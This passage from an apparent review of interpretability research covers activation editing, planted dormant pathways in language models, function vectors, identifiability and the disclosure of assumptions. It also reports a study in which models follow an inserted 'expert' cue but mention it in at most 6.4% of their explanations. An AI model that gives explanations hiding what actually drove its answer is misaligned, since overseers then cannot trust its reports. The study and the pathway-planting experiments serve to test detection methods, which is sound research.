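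½‖h′ − h*‖² − ½cos(h′, h*)

In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing interchange accuracy. In a small network trained on artificial data, a version of the penalty limited to the directions DAS found to matter reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%.

The penalty also helped when directions were learned on one group of classes and tested on another. In a regression across 30 training runs, distance from natural activations explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. But the runs used three training objectives, so part of this relationship may come from other differences between the objectives.

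The penalty discourages harmless departures as much as harmful ones, and a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway. The target can also be unnatural. In the four-input circuit, the average of class A is the midpoint that the circuit classifies as B.

### Planted pathways

In a real network, nobody knows which successful edits worked through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Each planted unit computes

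ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is higher than u·x on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them. Liu and Chen made about 1.4 million edits meant to change a verb's number or a pronoun's gender, and compared the outputs with the planted pathways on and off. If a successful edit failed once the pathways were off, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

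Distance from natural activations did not identify these false successes. Liu and Chen scored two standard distance measures by the chance that each ranks a random false success as farther from natural activations than a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the pronoun task, the measures scored 0.21 to 0.46, so false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task.

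Their own test instead limits each neuron in the later layers to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the logit difference disappears. In the four-input circuit, this would set u₃ back to 0 and leave u₁ unchanged, so the test would flag case 1 but not case 2. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 on planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their natural ranges.

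The method scored much lower, 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models, when Liu and Chen spread a pathway over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within its natural range. A variant that also limits combinations of neurons scored 0.73 to 0.85 in most cases, but was still near chance for pronouns on GPT-2 and Qwen.

DAS readily found the planted pathways, which shows the danger of choosing a direction for its effect. On the pronoun task, in models with the more detectable kinds of pathway, 81–100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways.

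Such pathways seem less common in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Qwen, Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the main directions of natural variation and the direction it had originally found. About 30% of DAS's successes on verb agreement then depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. These figures don't count hidden pathways that keep every neuron within its natural range, which the test often misses.

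Editing a second position as a control can help test whether an effect comes from general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) edited activations in Gemma 3 to find where the model prepares a statement of its own confidence. Edits at two adjacent token positions moved the activations by similar amounts but had very different effects on the stated confidence, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. The paper also argues that the edits stayed within natural variation because their cosine similarity to the original activations was above 0.99, but this limit is too loose to show that, since 95% of natural pairs had a cosine of at least 0.997. Even if the edits did stay within natural variation, Liu and Chen's results show that a small distance can't rule out a hidden pathway at the first position.

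### The changed thing may not be the named property

An edit can be natural and have a real effect but still carry more information than its label suggests. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied *function vectors*, which researchers often treat as representations of a task such as "give the opposite". A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the few attention heads that most affect performance on such tasks.

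To find these heads, they gave four language models examples such as "hot → cold, big → small" followed by a new word. They then broke the pattern by using mismatched pairs such as "house → cold", and patched in each head's average output from intact prompts. They took the function vectors from the heads that did most to restore the right answer. The prompts covered seven relations between words in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice.

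Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. The researchers therefore also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation regardless of prompt format. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a *concept vector*. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the top 20 heads for function vectors and the top 20 for concept vectors did not overlap.

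The difference is clear in a prompt that mixes opposites with French translations and ends with "salty →". Llama assigned a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added vectors for "opposite" taken from each format. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
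|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended French | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| English multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", and the bracket begins a multiple-choice answer. The function vector produces opposites in open-ended English, but it also carries the language and format of the prompts it came from. A researcher who tested only open-ended English would probably label it "opposite", when "opposite, in this kind of prompt" would be more accurate.

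The concept vector fits the label "opposite" better, but there is less evidence that the model uses it. Patching did not identify its heads, even when the researchers patched between formats. Adding the vector had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads may detect a relation that other heads use, or may be backups of the kind seen in self-repair. The researchers selected heads that respond to all seven relations, so they may have missed heads specific to one.

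### Several explanations can fit the same results

Even if an edit is natural and changes only grammatical number, the results may fit more than one account of how the network computes the verb. Joshi and colleagues describe this problem with three terms from causal inference. The *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the researcher's question. An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that researchers cannot distinguish with the available evidence. The estimand is *identifiable* if it has the same value under every hypothesis in that class, because the evidence is then enough to determine it.

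To see this in the two-unit network, where h₁ and h₂ both equal z, suppose we don't know how the network computes its output.

| Hypothesis | Output with no edit | Both units flipped | Only h₁ flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is 2·h₁ | 2z | −2z | −2z |
| Output is h₁ + h₂ | 2z | −2z | 0 |
| Output is 2·h₂ | 2z | −2z | 2z |

Neither recording activations nor flipping both units can distinguish the three hypotheses, however many times we repeat the experiment. A difference-of-means vector has the same limitation because it always changes both units. These two edits show only the effect of changing both units together. To find the effect of h₁ alone, we need an edit that changes h₁ without changing the other unit.

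If every favourable review in a dataset is about a comedy and every unfavourable one is about a drama, no analysis of those reviews can separate sentiment from topic. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet, and only with a magnet, because one is magnetised.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to test every candidate explanation, and counted the ones that survived. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

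Researchers first searched a network for circuits that compute XOR without the rest of the network. They found many that computed it perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations as logical steps. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for units that matched each algorithm's intermediate variables. Both algorithms reached 100% interchange accuracy, each at several places in the network, so the standard tests could not establish which algorithm the network followed or where.

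XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation can easily fit all of them. A task with more inputs might rule out more candidate explanations, but a large network also has far more of them, too many to check.

### Stating the assumptions

If several explanations fit the evidence, a researcher who prefers one must be relying on a further assumption. Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to state these assumptions, as economics papers do. They argue that researchers often report a good score on a measure as if it established the cause. The table gives their examples in simpler terms.

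| Method | Usual evidence | Assumption it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in logit difference | The patch did not work through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Steering with autoencoder features | Change in behaviour | The features are the network's own and do not divide further |
| DAS | Interchange accuracy | The search did not create a spurious match |
| Probing with ablation | Change in performance | The ablation removed the whole property |

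Under this proposal, researchers would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, what kind of argument supports it. In the main text, they would number their assumptions and give, for each one, a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a result that would count against it. They would also explain how their conclusions would change if that assumption failed.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They chose the papers deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. They also report finding no such section in 30 more papers, but the coders read only the titles, abstracts and basic details of those. An abstract rarely shows whether the main text has such a section, so the larger audit adds little on this point.

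Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half the claims could be read as going beyond what the methods supported. That estimate depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may not mean causally.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that disclosing assumptions could become boilerplate. Disclosure would be most useful where an assumption leads to an experiment. For instance, researchers who assume that a patch does not use a dormant pathway could test this by limiting later neurons to their natural ranges.

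### Results may not extend to new inputs

The result of an experiment on one set of sentences extends to others only if there is reason to think the model performs the same computation on them. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that failed when someone rephrased the question, and steering vectors whose strength was wrong for new kinds of input. Similarly, the multiple-choice function vector produced an opening bracket where an open-ended prompt needed an antonym.

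New inputs can also help eliminate rival explanations. If two hypotheses make the same prediction for every sentence tested so far, testing a sentence for which their predictions differ can distinguish them. For grammatical number, that might be a sentence where the subject and the noun nearest the verb differ in number. Testing more sentences where both are plural would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't distinguish the hypotheses.

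### When control is enough

Some researchers reply that they don't need to know whether a network normally uses a feature. Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic position that an explanation only has to help people predict or control a network, so it doesn't matter if several explanations succeed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a related change at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to practical problems. The team measured its progress on *proxy tasks*, testable stand-ins for the real goal. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* presents the change as a way to have more impact on the safety of current models.

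Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. An edit might succeed on the proxy for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere, so researchers still need evidence against such explanations. Joshi and colleagues argue that identifiability helps people predict when a method will stop working before they deploy it.

The pragmatic reply is convincing when the claim is about the edited network and people can test that network under the conditions where they will use it. If a vector makes a model answer in French on a wide range of realistic prompts, and the answers remain good, it doesn't matter whether the model normally uses that direction. But successful control is weak evidence of what the *unedited* network will do, because the edit may work through a hidden pathway, which cannot explain behaviour on inputs that never activate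 it.

### A test for claims about self-explanation

When a language model explains an answer, the explanation might draw on whatever caused the answer, or the model might make up a plausible reason afterwards. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard for testing claims about this. Researchers should compare each result with a control that goes through the same procedure but lacks the specific information they are testing for:

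specific effect = effect of the real edit − effect of the control edit

Eftekharizadeh gave models' answers a known cause by adding a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations mentioned the expert in at most 6.4% of cases. A model could still use the cue to produce its explanation without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh tested the internal computation in three ways, and fixed the criteria before looking at the final test data.

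One test looked for a small set of components that carried the cue's effect on the explanation. The best components had 1.85 times the effect of matched random ones, below the required factor of 2. Another test copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it. This changed the output by 0.194, but activations from a run with a different cue changed it by 0.189. Almost all the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of the cue.

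The third test used directions that predicted which answer the expert had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions explained about 95% of the variance in the relevant activation differences. Erasing them shifted the output 0.28% as much as changing the cue itself would. Erasing covariance-matched random directions had a smaller effect, so the test would have passed if that had been the only control. But erasing directions fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels produced 61–76% of the effect, and passing required clearly less than half.

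The scrambled control may be too strict. Its directions still combine differences between activations for different cues, so erasing them may remove some real information about the cue. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that scrambling changes more than the labels' meaning, and treats this control as a stress test rather than a way to isolate the cue's identity.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the criterion when the edit replaced the cue's value instead of erasing it. The effect was only 0.047% of the natural one, and the real edits were roughly 3 times as large as one kind of control edit and 12 times as large as the other. All the directions had length 1, but an edit's size also depends on how much the activations differ along the direction, so the larger effect may simply reflect a larger edit. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer that the model had to explain,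 so the design can't separate the effect of the cue's identity from the effect of that agreement.

Eftekharizadeh counts a failed test as "not established", not as evidence that the explanation ignored the cue. The model might store the cue nonlinearly, in another subspace or across several positions. The third test also edited the layer where the cue was easiest to decode (layer 2 or 3 in the models for which the paper gives the layer), but the explanation may depend on later layers. The edit changed only one token position, and the sentence about the expert stayed in the prompt, so the model could reread it while writing its explanation.
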